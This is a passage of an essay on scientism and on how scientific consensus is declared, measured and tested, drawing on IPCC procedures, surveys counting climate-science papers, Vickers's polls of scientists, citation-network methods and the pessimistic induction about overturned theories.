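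A related sign of scientism is the search for a single "scientific method". In a 1993 case, the US Supreme Court suggested that expert testimony must be knowledge reached by this method, although philosophers have never agreed on what it is. Haack believes scientists guess at an answer and check it, as any careful investigator does, but with much better instruments and mathematics. She quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who described the method as "doing one's damnedest with one's mind, no holds barred".

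The next sign is trying to use science to answer questions beyond its scope. A 2009 paper in The Lancet argued that when medical resources are scarce, adolescents and young adults should come before infants and older people. As evidence, it cited surveys in which most people supposedly thought an adolescent's death worse than an infant's. A survey can show what people think is right, but the majority may be mistaken.

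The last sign of scientism is denying the worth of anything that isn't science. In 2010 the physicists Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow wrote that "philosophy is dead" because it had not kept up with physics. Kidd replies that many philosophers of physics know quantum theory well.

Pigliucci accepts most of Haack's list but doubts the two signs about sharp boundaries and a special method, because the enthusiasts he has in mind do nearly the opposite and stretch "science" to cover all reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that critics of scientism often rely on a boundary themselves, since they can't accuse science of overreaching without some idea of its limits. Haack can mostly answer this, because she accepts rough distinctions and rejects only sharp ones. But wanting to separate medicine from quackery is not, by itself, a sign of excessive respect for science.

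The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks the list describes "active" scientism, such as Dawkins's attacks on religion, and misses a "passive" kind. His examples include the food laboratory at Cornell University whose studies of eating habits were widely publicised before journals retracted many of them, and a paper claiming that hurricanes with female names kill more people. The fault in these cases was blind trust in random assignment, statistical significance and peer review, rather than an attempt to extend science into subjects where it doesn't belong. Haack's point about borrowed trappings covers some of this, but Gelman's distinction is still useful. "Trust the science" probably encourages the passive kind much more than the active kind, since many people who would never look to physics for moral advice will believe almost anything published in a journal.

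One of Gelman's readers objected that scientism differs from ordinary science only in degree, since every scientist makes some assumptions without stating or testing them. The reader added that a critic who calls a whole area of research "scientism" may be dismissing it without looking at the details. Gelman replied that such labels had helped him and his colleagues understand what was wrong with particular studies. Haack herself says that the line between respect and excessive deference is often fine. A difference of degree can still matter, as it does between a dose of medicine and an overdose. But because the difference is one of degree, critics can't show that a piece of research is scientism just by counting signs. They have to say which assumption was doubtful and how much depended on it.

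### Scientism as an insult

Haack admits that people who defend religion, or the independence of ethics, sometimes call an argument "scientistic" instead of answering it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the accusation a smear that religious critics use against any scientific theory they really dislike. Makuła cites a 2003 article that defended homeopathy by accusing mainstream medicine of scientism. Pigliucci agrees that people misuse the word, but they also misuse "pseudoscience" and "scepticism", which hardly anyone wants to give up.

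A reader can test an accusation of scientism by asking which step in the argument science supposedly can't support. Homeopaths claim that their remedies make patients better, and clinical trials can test that, so the accusation fails. It is more reasonable in the dispute over free will. In 2023 the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argued that genes, neurons and other influences on behaviour leave no room for free will, and the historian Jessica Riskin called his argument scientistic. Riskin may be wrong about free will, but she has identified a real gap in his argument. Even if biology could explain everything people do, Sapolsky would still need to show that a free choice must have no such explanation. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries, and brain scans won't settle the question.

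### Deferring without scientism

Makuła recommends a strategy he calls scientophilia. When credible experts on a question agree, a layperson should adopt their view, and when they don't, she should suspend judgement. The strategy doesn't depend on any claim about the limits of knowledge. Believers in strong scientism think philosophers can't know anything about the nature of reality, whereas Makuła says only that philosophers haven't reached a consensus, and that laypeople should follow them if they ever do. He would also trust experts who aren't scientists, such as a woodcutter on how to hold an axe, and people don't need an expert for some things, such as knowing what is in their own pockets.

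The strategy also requires people to change their minds when the scientific consensus changes. When astronomers decided in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, most people stopped calling it one. Makuła says that someone following his advice in 1991 would have thought it likely, but not certain, that humans were warming the climate, because a sizeable minority of climate scientists still disagreed. If climate scientists all reversed their view in 2034, that person should too.

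Makuła admits that his rule has weaknesses. People following it would have dismissed Einstein before other physicists accepted his ideas. Homeopaths have their own peer-reviewed journals and can convincingly imitate a consensus.

He also advises believing an opinion no more strongly than the share of experts who hold it. This is a mistake because that share isn't the probability that the opinion is true. A modest majority of independent judges can be almost certainly right, but a nearly unanimous group can easily be wrong if most of its members copied a few others.

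A person can defer completely to scientists without being scientistic. A father's only reason for believing that vaccines do not cause autism might be that medical societies in many countries say so. He has never read a study and gives his own opinion no weight. His trust is not exaggerated, because he is relying on people who have studied the question. Whether his deference becomes scientism depends on how widely he defers, how confident he is and how open he is to changing his mind.

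The father would extend the scope of the experts' authority too far if he thought they could also settle whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children, which depends partly on how much parents' freedom to choose is worth. But Haack warns against separating facts from values too neatly. She thinks facts about what helps people flourish are relevant to what is good, though they never settle it alone. The father should therefore listen carefully to the doctors before deciding about the schools.

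His confidence should roughly match the experts'. If he is as certain about every infant vaccine as he is about MMR, he is more certain than a careful epidemiologist is, so he is no longer deferring to her. He should also be willing to change his mind when the experts change theirs, as they did about RotaShield.

A person can pass one of these tests and fail another. Someone who believes every new health headline constantly revises her opinions but is overconfident each time. Rosenberg stresses that scientists make mistakes and correct them, yet he extends the authority of science to everything. Scientism doesn't require deference, since Hawking relied on his own judgement when he declared philosophy dead.

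Confidence is probably the hardest of the three for an outsider to get right. She can often tell when a question is partly about values, and she can ask herself what would change her mind. But she usually hears about findings from officials or journalists, who may have left out the scientists' doubts.

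## How scientific consensus is declared and measured

An outsider who wants to be as confident as the experts has to find out what they think. She will usually rely on a statement from a committee that has read the research, or on a count of papers or a poll of scientists. *Consensus, or Not* calls the committee's statement a "consensus of scientists" and reserves "scientific consensus" for the stable body of ideas that organises a field. A committee can issue its statement before the field has such a body of ideas.

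Committees also mean different things by "consensus". Flater (2024) compared their rules in *Measuring social consensus*. In the G20 group of large economies, one vote against a report defeats it. The International Organization for Standardization requires only that no important party keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The engineers who set technical standards for the internet look for "rough consensus", for which 51 per cent is too few and 99 per cent is more than enough. The leaders of the last two bodies decide whether the members agree enough, so an announcement of consensus is itself an expert judgement rather than a measurement. Some groups treat silence as consent, which can commit them to a decision that no member supports.

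### How the IPCC reaches its conclusions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988, assesses published research but does none of its own. Volunteer scientists carry out the assessments under procedures that the IPCC (2013) has amended several times. Governments agree on an outline, then they and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's scientific leaders choose among the nominees. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC (2026) appointed 664 authors from more than 100 countries.

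The authors invite outside experts to comment on a first draft. For the volume on physical science, the IPCC (2026) scheduled this review for 10 August to 2 October 2026. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The equivalent volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, received about 78,000 comments.

Finally, government delegates meet the authors and approve a Summary for Policymakers line by line. They accept the long chapters behind it as a whole (IPCC, 2024). After that, the authors can make substantive changes to a chapter only to keep it consistent with the summary. A quotation from "the IPCC" is therefore worth tracing to either the summary, whose wording governments negotiated, or a chapter.

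The authors grade their conclusions according to a guide from 2010. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told them to judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these the authors choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence is a verbal judgement and does not correspond to a probability. When the authors can estimate a probability, they use a second set of terms:

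| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An "unlikely" disaster may therefore have almost a one-in-three chance of happening. Authors may also state a finding as fact, without qualifiers, if the evidence is overwhelming.

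Grading lets readers see how much stronger a conclusion has become, which they would miss if they knew only that "scientists agree". In 2001 the panel concluded that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. It changed this to "very likely" in 2007, and in 2013 it judged human influence "extremely likely" (at least 95 per cent) to be the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 the panel called it "unequivocal" that humans had warmed the planet. But Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* notes that the panel has not updated the framework since 2010, although critics complain that authors apply it inconsistently and that the difference between the scales is unclear.

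### The pressure to agree

Mastrandrea and colleagues warned authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become too confident in it. They suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion begins, which keeps the estimates independent. If the estimates varied widely, the group would see that its members agree less than their joint text implies.

Scientists writing a consensus report can also reach agreement by leaving things out. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Those figures excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because the IPCC thought too little was known to estimate it. The IPCC mentioned the omission in its report, but many readers saw only the numbers. Later that year, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued that the search for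 consensus had hidden the risk policymakers most needed to know about.

Governments add a different kind of pressure. At the 2014 approval meeting in Berlin, they edited one summary to remove figures that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because the groupings might have affected treaty negotiations. The figures remained in the underlying report. Governments also argue about timing. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that some wanted the seventh assessment ready for a 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement, while others wanted more time to read it, and neither side would compromise.

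In return, governments find it harder to disown the result. *Governmental Approval* quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, telling governments that they "have full ownership of its contents". Oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia take part in the line-by-line approval, so a summary is unlikely to include an alarming sentence that the chapters don't support, and more likely to omit a true but awkward one.

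### An expert medical panel

From 1977 to 2013 the US National Institutes of Health ran consensus conferences whose panels worked somewhat like juries. The organisers chose doctors, researchers and members of the public who had no financial stake in the question and had not taken a strong public position on it. The panel listened to specialists for about a day and a half, then wrote a statement, often late into the night, and presented it on the third day.

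In 1994 one of these panels recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacteria that Barry Marshall had swallowed ten years earlier. The philosopher of science Miriam Solomon has argued that such conferences usually took place after the specialists had agreed, so they did more to spread a consensus than to create one. An outsider can still learn from such a panel, because its members had no reputation to protect and could have found the specialists' case weak.

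But the deadline gave panellists a reason to settle on wording everybody could accept. In 1997 a panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties and said each woman should decide for herself. Some members then dissented. The US Senate voted 98 to 0 to support screening, and the National Cancer Institute soon recommended it. Much of the dispute was about how to weigh a small reduction in deaths against many false alarms, and the specialists who presented the evidence had no special authority on that question.

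The IPCC's authors know the research far better than a jury could after a day and a half, but unlike jurors, they are often judging their own field, and sometimes their own papers.

In a third method, called Delphi, experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In a news story, *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life* (2026), Solomon says this can bring people to agree, because people who talk to each other sometimes change their views. They may have heard a good argument, or they may be tired of being the exception. First-round answers are the most independent, so readers should look for a report that includes them.

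### Counting papers and scientists

Researchers have tried to count scientific opinion on human-caused global warming more often than on any other subject. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes published an analysis of 928 abstracts of journal papers published between 1993 and 2003 that matched the search term "global climate change". She compared them with the IPCC's 2001 statement that most of the recent warming was likely due to greenhouse gases. Three-quarters accepted the statement explicitly or implicitly, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it. The social anthropologist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 that rejected or doubted it, but later conceded that only one did, a statement by an association of petroleum geologists.

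If the 928 abstracts were a random sample, the true share of rejections could still have been about 0.3 per cent (3 ÷ 928), even though none were found. The IPCC itself thought the statement only 66 to 90 per cent likely at the time. When scientists unanimously agree that something is probable, an outsider who treats it as certain goes further than they do.

In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported on a survey of 10,257 earth scientists, of whom 3,146 replied. Asked whether human activity was "a significant contributing factor" in changing average global temperatures, 82 per cent of respondents said yes. Among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, 75 out of 77 (97 per cent) said yes. Only 47 per cent of economic geologists, who study oil and minerals, agreed.

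Critics mocked the claim of a worldwide consensus because it was based on 77 people. The small number makes the percentage imprecise, but the true figure for such specialists is still very probably above 90 per cent. The wording of the survey question is a bigger weakness. Somebody who thinks humans have caused a third of the warming could call that "significant", and so could many self-described climate sceptics.

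John Cook and colleagues published the best-known count in 2013. They collected 11,944 abstracts, published from 1991 to 2011, that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers from Cook's website, Skeptical Science, which rebuts climate sceptics, rated each abstract at least twice without seeing the authors' names. They rated 3,896 as endorsing human-caused warming, 78 as rejecting it, 40 as uncertain about the cause and 7,930 as taking no position. The famous 97 per cent is the share endorsing human-caused warming once the abstracts that took no position are excluded.

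The same abstracts yield very different percentages:

| What is counted | Abstracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing, out of all abstracts | 3,896 of 11,944 | 33% |
| Endorsing, out of those that addressed the cause | 3,896 of 4,014 | 97% |
| Not rejecting, out of all abstracts | 11,866 of 11,944 | 99% |
| Saying humans cause most of the warming, out of all abstracts | 64 of 11,944 | 0.5% |
| Saying humans cause most of it, out of those that said whether humans cause more or less than half | 64 of 73 | 88% |

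David Legates and three other critics used a version of the method in the fourth row. They judged that only 41 of the 64 abstracts said that humans had caused most of the warming, which is 0.3 per cent of all the abstracts in the study, and took that as the consensus. By that method there would be hardly any consensus on evolution either, because biologists seldom state in an abstract that they accept it. Most of the papers that took no position were about something else, such as the effect of warming on a crop.

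The geologist James Powell counted every paper that did not reject human-caused warming as accepting it, which gave a consensus of 99.99 per cent. But some of the authors he counted may have been undecided. Leaving out papers that state no position is fairer than counting them for or against the consensus, provided that their authors hold much the same views as the rest.

Cook's team checked this by asking authors to rate their own papers in full. About 1,200 authors rated 2,142 papers, and the share taking no position was 36 per cent, down from 66 per cent when volunteers rated only the abstracts. Of the papers that took a position, 97 per cent endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, the same share as before. This answers much of the worry about abstracts that took no position and about volunteers who had already made up their minds, but not all of it, since only 14 per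 cent of the authors contacted replied.

The economist Richard Tol objected that the volunteers had often disagreed with each other, and estimated that correcting their errors would lower the figure to about 91 per cent. Cook's team replied that Tol's correction implied about 300 more papers rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody could find. Tol himself thinks the literature overwhelmingly supports the view that humans are changing the climate.

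A stronger objection is that counting papers is a poor way to count independent judgements. About three-quarters of the endorsements were implicit. An engineer who proposes a way to capture carbon dioxide assumes that the gas warms the planet, and would probably have assumed so even if climate scientists were mistaken. In Goldman's terms, that engineer is a reflector of other people's opinions. The count is therefore a much better measure of how widely researchers accept the claim than of how many have tested it.

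### Later studies of the climate consensus

In 2016 Cook, Oreskes, Doran and other researchers who had measured the consensus on climate change combined their results. They found that 90 to 100 per cent of publishing climate scientists accepted human-caused warming, depending on the question and on who counted as an expert, and several studies came out near 97 per cent. They were reviewing their own work, but they included studies with lower figures.

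In one survey, Bart Verheggen and colleagues asked a harder question than Doran and Zimmerman had. Of the respondents with more than ten climate-related publications, 90 per cent said greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant cause of recent warming. In 2021, Krista Myers and colleagues repeated the Doran survey with 2,780 respondents, but asked whether the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. About 91 per cent of all respondents said it was, as did 98.7 per cent of 153 people whose climate expertise the researchers had confirmed.

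The same year, Mark Lynas and two colleagues took a random sample of 3,000 papers from 88,125 published since 2012. Of the 2,718 relevant papers, four were sceptical. That is 99.9 per cent agreement if silent papers count as agreeing, and about 99.6 per cent if they are left out. A search of the whole collection for words that sceptics tend to use found 28 sceptical papers. The choice of denominator mattered much less than in the table above because nobody divided the explicit endorsements alone by the whole sample.

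These studies establish that nearly all scientists who publish on the climate accept that humans are warming it. Verheggen's and Myers's surveys extend this to the claim that humans are the main cause. A tweet from Barack Obama's account in May 2013 went well beyond Cook's results in saying that 97 per cent of scientists agreed climate change was "real, man-made and dangerous". Cook's team had counted papers, and had not asked whether warming was dangerous. The figure also doesn't predict how hot the planet will get, show whether a carbon tax is a good idea, or mean that the claim has a 97 per cent chance of being true. The IPCC's 2021 report is a much better source for the size of the human contribution. It estimated that humans had caused about 1.07 °C of warming since the late nineteenth century, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C.

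In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) asked how much disagreement there was about climate change, on a scale where 1 meant "very little" and 2 meant "some". Climate scientists averaged between 1.0 and 1.2, and university students and alumni between 1.6 and 1.8. Astrophysicists rated their own dispute about cosmic rays at 2.0. The climate scientists were also quicker than the astrophysicists to suspect that an expert who rejected the dominant view was badly informed. That suspicion may well be correct, but it matters for surveys restricted to "real" experts. If a field stops treating dissenters as experts, its measured agreement will rise without anyone changing their mind.

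### A standing poll of scientists

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, is trying to make such surveys quick and routine. Reliable percentages matter to him because he has argued that claims with at least 95 per cent agreement are never overturned. According to Coda Story, he made his first attempt in 2022, when he emailed Durham scientists to ask whether colours exist in the external world. He expected them to agree that colours don't, but they argued about what the question meant.

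The next attempt was much larger. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, published in December 2024, Vickers, Adamo and colleagues recruited a coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries. In June 2023 the coordinators emailed 20,085 scientists, mostly colleagues at their own institution. Each scientist chose one of five responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to a single statement that science had established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19.

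The team received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 33.9 per cent. Vickers and colleagues attribute this rate, which is higher than in most surveys of scientists, to the personal invitation and a survey that takes ten seconds. Overall, 93.2 per cent agreed, but people who replied late agreed less often. Agreement was 95.2 per cent among the first 4,505 replies, so it must have been about 89 per cent among the remaining 2,302. If the scientists who never replied resembled the late ones, agreement among everyone invited would be about 91 per cent.

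That seems low for something hardly any scientist doubts. In *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life*, Cook says that surveying too many kinds of scientists can undermine the results. Doran's results for economic geologists support his point, but the Covid survey doesn't, because 93.5 per cent of its physicists agreed, slightly above the survey's average.

At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78 per cent of the scientists surveyed agreed that it was "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes Covid-19. The coordinator had introduced herself as a philosopher, and the phrase sounds awkward in Spanish. Six months later, the team asked CONICET scientists whether "scientific evidence shows us" that a virus causes Covid-19, and 142 out of 143 agreed. The new wording apparently raised agreement by 21 points, a larger difference than the one at issue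 in most disputes about consensus.

Vickers and colleagues therefore advise against taking any single percentage literally. They propose using 93 per cent as a baseline, so that a similar result on another claim, with the same method and wording, would count as a solid consensus. This is sensible, but one statement is a weak basis for a standard, because a sentence about climate change could confuse people in different ways or attract more protest votes.

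The team also argues that percentages protect the public from misleading petitions. The Discovery Institute, which opposes the theory of evolution, has gathered more than 1,000 signatures from people with scientific training. If there are ten million such people in the world, 1,000 dissenters are compatible with 99.99 per cent agreement. Agreement could also be much lower, since most people who have not signed have probably never seen the petition. For the same reason, a petition organised by either side can't show what percentage of scientists agree.

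### Agreement without much evidence

The network has since polled astrobiologists, who study the possibility of life beyond Earth. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, 2024) found that 86.6 per cent of 521 astrobiologists thought it likely that at least basic life exists elsewhere in the universe, while fewer than 2 per cent disagreed. A smaller majority, 58.2 per cent, thought intelligent life likely. In a comparison group of other scientists, who might be expected to favour the idea less, 88.4 per cent also thought basic life likely.

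Nobody has found any such life, so the wide agreement is not based on direct evidence. Vickers and colleagues used the IPCC's grid and concluded that the result justified moderate but not high confidence. A reviewer thought even moderate confidence was too high, because there was effectively no evidence. The researchers then asked four people at an astrobiology centre to score the evidence, and the four agreed on seven out of ten after talking for about 20 minutes. They were counting indirect evidence, and the claim is only that life is "likely", but they were the kind of group that Mastrandrea and colleagues warned about.

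In 2025 the network polled the same community within days of two announcements. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues report in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* that only 6.6 per cent agreed that scientists had probably found life on the distant planet K2-18b, where astronomers had reported possible traces of a gas that living things produce on Earth. 15.1 per cent agreed in the case of a spotted rock on Mars. The surveys usefully corrected headlines that had presented both as breakthroughs.

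They also show how hard it is to interpret a neutral answer, which 28 per cent of respondents gave for the planet and 40 per cent for the rock. Vickers (2026) says in *Could it be aliens* that it may mean the evidence is inconclusive, the respondent has an intermediate level of confidence, or the claim is too speculative to judge. His team converted the answers into probabilities, counting each neutral answer as 50 per cent, and got averages of 28 per cent for K2-18b and 41 per cent for Mars. Leaving out the neutral answers would reduce these to about 20 and 35 per cent. Both methods show that astrobiologists found the Martian evidence more persuasive, so that ranking is more reliable than the averages themselves.

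James Ladyman, a philosopher who defends scientism as a stance, told Coda Story that polling misrepresents how science works. Scientists reach agreement through conferences and journals, and when an institution wants to take a position, it appoints a committee to write a report rather than giving every member a vote. He is right that a report contains reasons and a poll doesn't. But a poll can reveal disagreement that a committee conceals, because anonymous respondents don't have to agree on a text. An anonymous poll of geneticists in 1956 would have shown how divided they were about radiation.

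The network, now called C-SCOPE, says more than 80 institutions have provisionally agreed to take part. As of June 2026, Vickers planned to survey scientists about climate change and other politically contentious subjects but had not yet done so.

### Finding consensus in citations

In 2010, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed measuring consensus from citation patterns, without polling scientists or interpreting the content of papers. They collected papers on a disputed question, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and mapped which ones cited which. They reasoned that when scientists are divided, each camp mostly cites its own members. As the dispute ends, the network divides less clearly into camps.

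A quantity called modularity measures the division:

modularity = share of citations within camps − share expected if papers cited one another at random.

Modularity is the share of citations that fall within camps minus the share expected by chance. With two equally large camps, chance would put half the citations within camps, so modularity is 0.4 if 90 per cent are within camps and 0.1 if 60 per cent are. A computer program finds the camps by searching for the grouping with the highest modularity. Shwed and Bearman adjusted modularity for the size of the network and tracked it over time. The adjusted figure fell as scientists came to accept that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They also found little sign of scientific division over vaccines and autism, despite the public controversy.

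The method works on thousands of papers, and scientists can't adjust their answers to please a pollster. But it treats every citation alike. In 2012 Jeroen Bruggeman and colleagues objected that scientists also cite papers to attack them, so two opposing camps can look like one community. In an extreme case, Elizabeth Suelzer and colleagues examined 1,153 works that cited Andrew Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine and found that about 73 per cent did so negatively. Conversely, researchers who agree completely may form separate clusters because some study mice and others study patients.

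Modularity also doesn't show what scientists agree on, so someone has to read the papers to learn whether the consensus is that coffee causes cancer or that it doesn't. Researchers who have all copied one influential mistake would look just as united as researchers who have checked their results.

Counting words instead of citations has similar problems. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, looked for 42 words such as "agree" and "support" in physics abstracts that commented on earlier work. They found more of these words when a subfield's concepts formed fewer separate clusters. But one of their examples of consensus is an abstract that describes a simulation as "in excellent agreement with experimental observations". Agreement between a calculation and an experiment is first-order evidence for the calculation, but little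 evidence of whether other physicists believe it.

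## How often settled science has been overturned

A poll of scientists, however accurate, is of little use if the claims they agree on often turn out to be false. People who distrust a consensus frequently point out that scientists have been sure and wrong before. In 1903 the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that the chance of new discoveries displacing the fundamental laws of physics was "exceedingly remote". Einstein published the special theory of relativity two years later. Vickers quotes Michelson and adds that even Naomi Oreskes, the historian who counted climate papers and defends trust in science, has written that "scientific truths are perishable".

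### The pessimistic induction

The pessimistic induction is the argument that today's scientific theories are probably false because successful past theories turned out to be false. The argument is older than its name, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* traces it to Paris in the 1890s, when intellectuals declared the "bankruptcy of science" and Leo Tolstoy predicted that posterity would regard at least some of what his century called science the way his contemporaries regarded medieval philosophy.

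Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, gave the best-known version of the argument from overturned theories. He argued against philosophers who said that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a wide range of things and made predictions that came true, then listed a dozen successful theories about things that do not exist. For example, doctors once explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and chemists explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston.

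Laudan's best example is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light as air carries sound. Augustin Fresnel's ether theory implied that a bright spot should appear in the middle of a round object's shadow, and experimenters found one. James Clerk Maxwell, a leading physicist of the period, thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists have since abandoned it.

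Laudan guessed that for every successful theory about things that exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories about things that don't exist. Taken literally, that would give a successful theory today about one chance in seven of being right. But he did not count the theories, and philosophers don't agree on what counts as one theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also objects that the evidence for the theory of bodily fluids was never remotely as good as the evidence for modern medicine.

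Even if most successful theories of the past were false, success could still be good evidence of truth. Suppose scientists propose 1,000 theories, of which only 20 are true. All the true theories succeed, and so do 49 (5 per cent) of the 980 false ones. Most of the successful theories, 49 out of 69, are then false. But a successful theory still has a 29 per cent chance of being true, compared with 2 per cent for theories in general.

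Moti Mizrahi, the defender of weak scientism, tried to replace Laudan's list with a random sample. He collected 124 theories from various sources and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of them, had abandoned 15 per cent and were debating the rest. This isn't a reliable rate either, because 40 is a small sample and such sources seldom include forgotten failures.

### Theories nobody has thought of

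In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence as well as the ones they accepted, so they are probably failing to think of some now. He called these theories "unconceived alternatives". They matter because scientists usually accept a theory for doing better than its known rivals, which is a good reason only if the right theory is among those they have considered. In 1800, for example, physicists knew of no serious rival to Newton's theory of gravity. Einstein's general theory of relativity would have fitted their observations equally well, but nobody thought of it for more than a century.

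Nobody can list the theories that scientists have overlooked, but the possibility that such theories exist threatens some claims much more than others. Physicists may well have overlooked a better account of what gravity is, but it is hard to imagine an overlooked alternative to the claim that oxygen atoms are heavier than hydrogen atoms. Vickers uses the example of oxygen and hydrogen in a conference abstract, *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, and expects most philosophers who doubt scientific theories to accept that claim. A new theory is also less of a threat if it keeps most of what the old one got right.

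### What survives of an old theory

Newton's mechanics is the standard example of a theory that remained useful after it was replaced. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's theory attributes 531 of these to the pull of the other planets. In 1915 Einstein explained the remaining 43, but he kept Newton's explanation of the 531 and made sure his equations gave nearly the same answers as Newton's where gravity is weak and speeds are low.

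The two formulas for momentum show how close the answers can be:

Newton: momentum = mass × speed

Einstein: momentum = mass × speed ÷ √(1 − speed² ÷ c²), where c is the speed of light.

Newton's and Einstein's formulas differ by one part in 200 million at the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's answer is 2.3 times Newton's. Engineers still use Newton's formula to design bridges.

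Newton's predictions about gravity have held up better than his explanation of it. He described gravity as a force between distant bodies, which Einstein replaced with the curvature of space and time. Similarly, physicists still use Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, though they no longer think the equations describe an ether.

Some philosophers therefore recommend believing only the parts of a theory that produced its successes, but those parts are hard to identify in advance. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, imagines somebody who believes that all swans are white and correctly predicts the colour of the next swan in the Italian town of Urbino. The belief is false, because Australia has black swans, but the prediction needed only the narrower belief that swans in Urbino are white. He can work this out only after he hears about Australia.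 A cautious person can still trust a theory's predictions most in the conditions where scientists have tested it, and trust its account of the underlying reality somewhat less.

### Whether old failures are a fair sample

The number of scientific papers published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, infers that scientists have done at least 95 per cent of all their work since 1915 and at least 80 per cent since 1950. They abandoned every theory on Laudan's list before 1915, during the first 5 per cent of that work, so it is somewhat unfair to judge today's science by that list.

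The philosopher Brad Wray replied that earlier scientists could have made the same argument. If the amount of research doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of it will always have been done in the previous 60 years, which is three doublings. A physicist in 1890 could therefore have dismissed most past failures as too old to matter, just before relativity and quantum theory transformed physics.

Wray's reply shows that growth alone does not protect theories from being overturned. But it treats science in every period as equally far from the truth, which is implausible. Einstein's theory of gravity has passed far more demanding tests than the ancient theory that crystal spheres carry the planets. In *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, Fahrbach (2016) similarly argues that today's best theories have had much more predictive success than any refuted theory. This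 is a stronger argument than counting papers, but it applies only to the best theories, not to claims with a far weaker record, such as a new claim that some food prevents cancer.

### Vickers's 95 per cent rule

Vickers, who is trying to set up a standing poll of scientists, asks about particular claims instead of whole theories. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, argues that people can identify claims that will last for as long as science does, using only second-order evidence. A claim will last if it meets two conditions:

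- At least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would state it without caveats and, if asked, would call it an "established scientific fact".
- Those scientists form a large, international community with a substantial diversity of perspectives.

He says no claim meeting both conditions has ever been overturned. A claim that doesn't meet them, such as one that only 80 per cent of scientists accept, may also be true and lasting.

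His carefully worded examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. Scientists could revise everything they believe about how smoke damages cells and still think that smoking causes cancer. Such wording makes the rule more plausible but less useful, since people who appeal to science are often arguing about details, such as the size of a risk.

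The best evidence for the rule comes from claims that scientists agreed on before they could check them by observation, because the later observations could have proved them wrong. Chemists were sure that benzene molecules were hexagonal rings long before microscopes could show them. Vickers says that whenever scientists reached a solid consensus before they had the instruments to check it, the consensus turned out to be right.

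Three philosophers, David Harker, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Nicola Mößner, criticised Vickers's rule in reviews of his book. In his reply, *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers concedes that people cannot easily tell whether 95 per cent of scientists agree. It is even harder to tell for the past, because nobody polled the physicists of 1890 and historians have to estimate their agreement from textbooks and letters. According to Alai, Vickers holds that whenever a widely accepted claim was later overturned, at least 6 per cent or so of the specialists had still been debating it. No historian can measure opinion that precisely. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because a historian who knows that a claim was overturned will search hard for people who doubted it, but may dismiss those who doubted a surviving claim as cranks.

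Classical physics looks like a counterexample to Vickers's rule, since physicists before Einstein overwhelmingly accepted Newton's laws. Vickers answers that these physicists, a small number of wealthy white men from a few Western countries, weren't diverse enough. He says he is "free to stipulate" how much diversity the rule requires. That is logically correct, because he claims only that meeting the rule is enough. But nobody can test a rule properly if its author can raise the standard whenever a counterexample appears. He also cites research on overconfidence to suggest that a community with more women would have been more cautious. Perhaps it would, but the women would have had the same evidence, nearly all of which supported Newton.

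De Melo-Martín suspected that the reasoning was circular, with people deciding how much diversity is enough by looking at which claims have lasted. Vickers replied that they can start from claims they can confirm in other ways, such as the movement of continents, which satellites now measure. This would avoid the circularity, but he has not yet worked out how much diversity those cases required.

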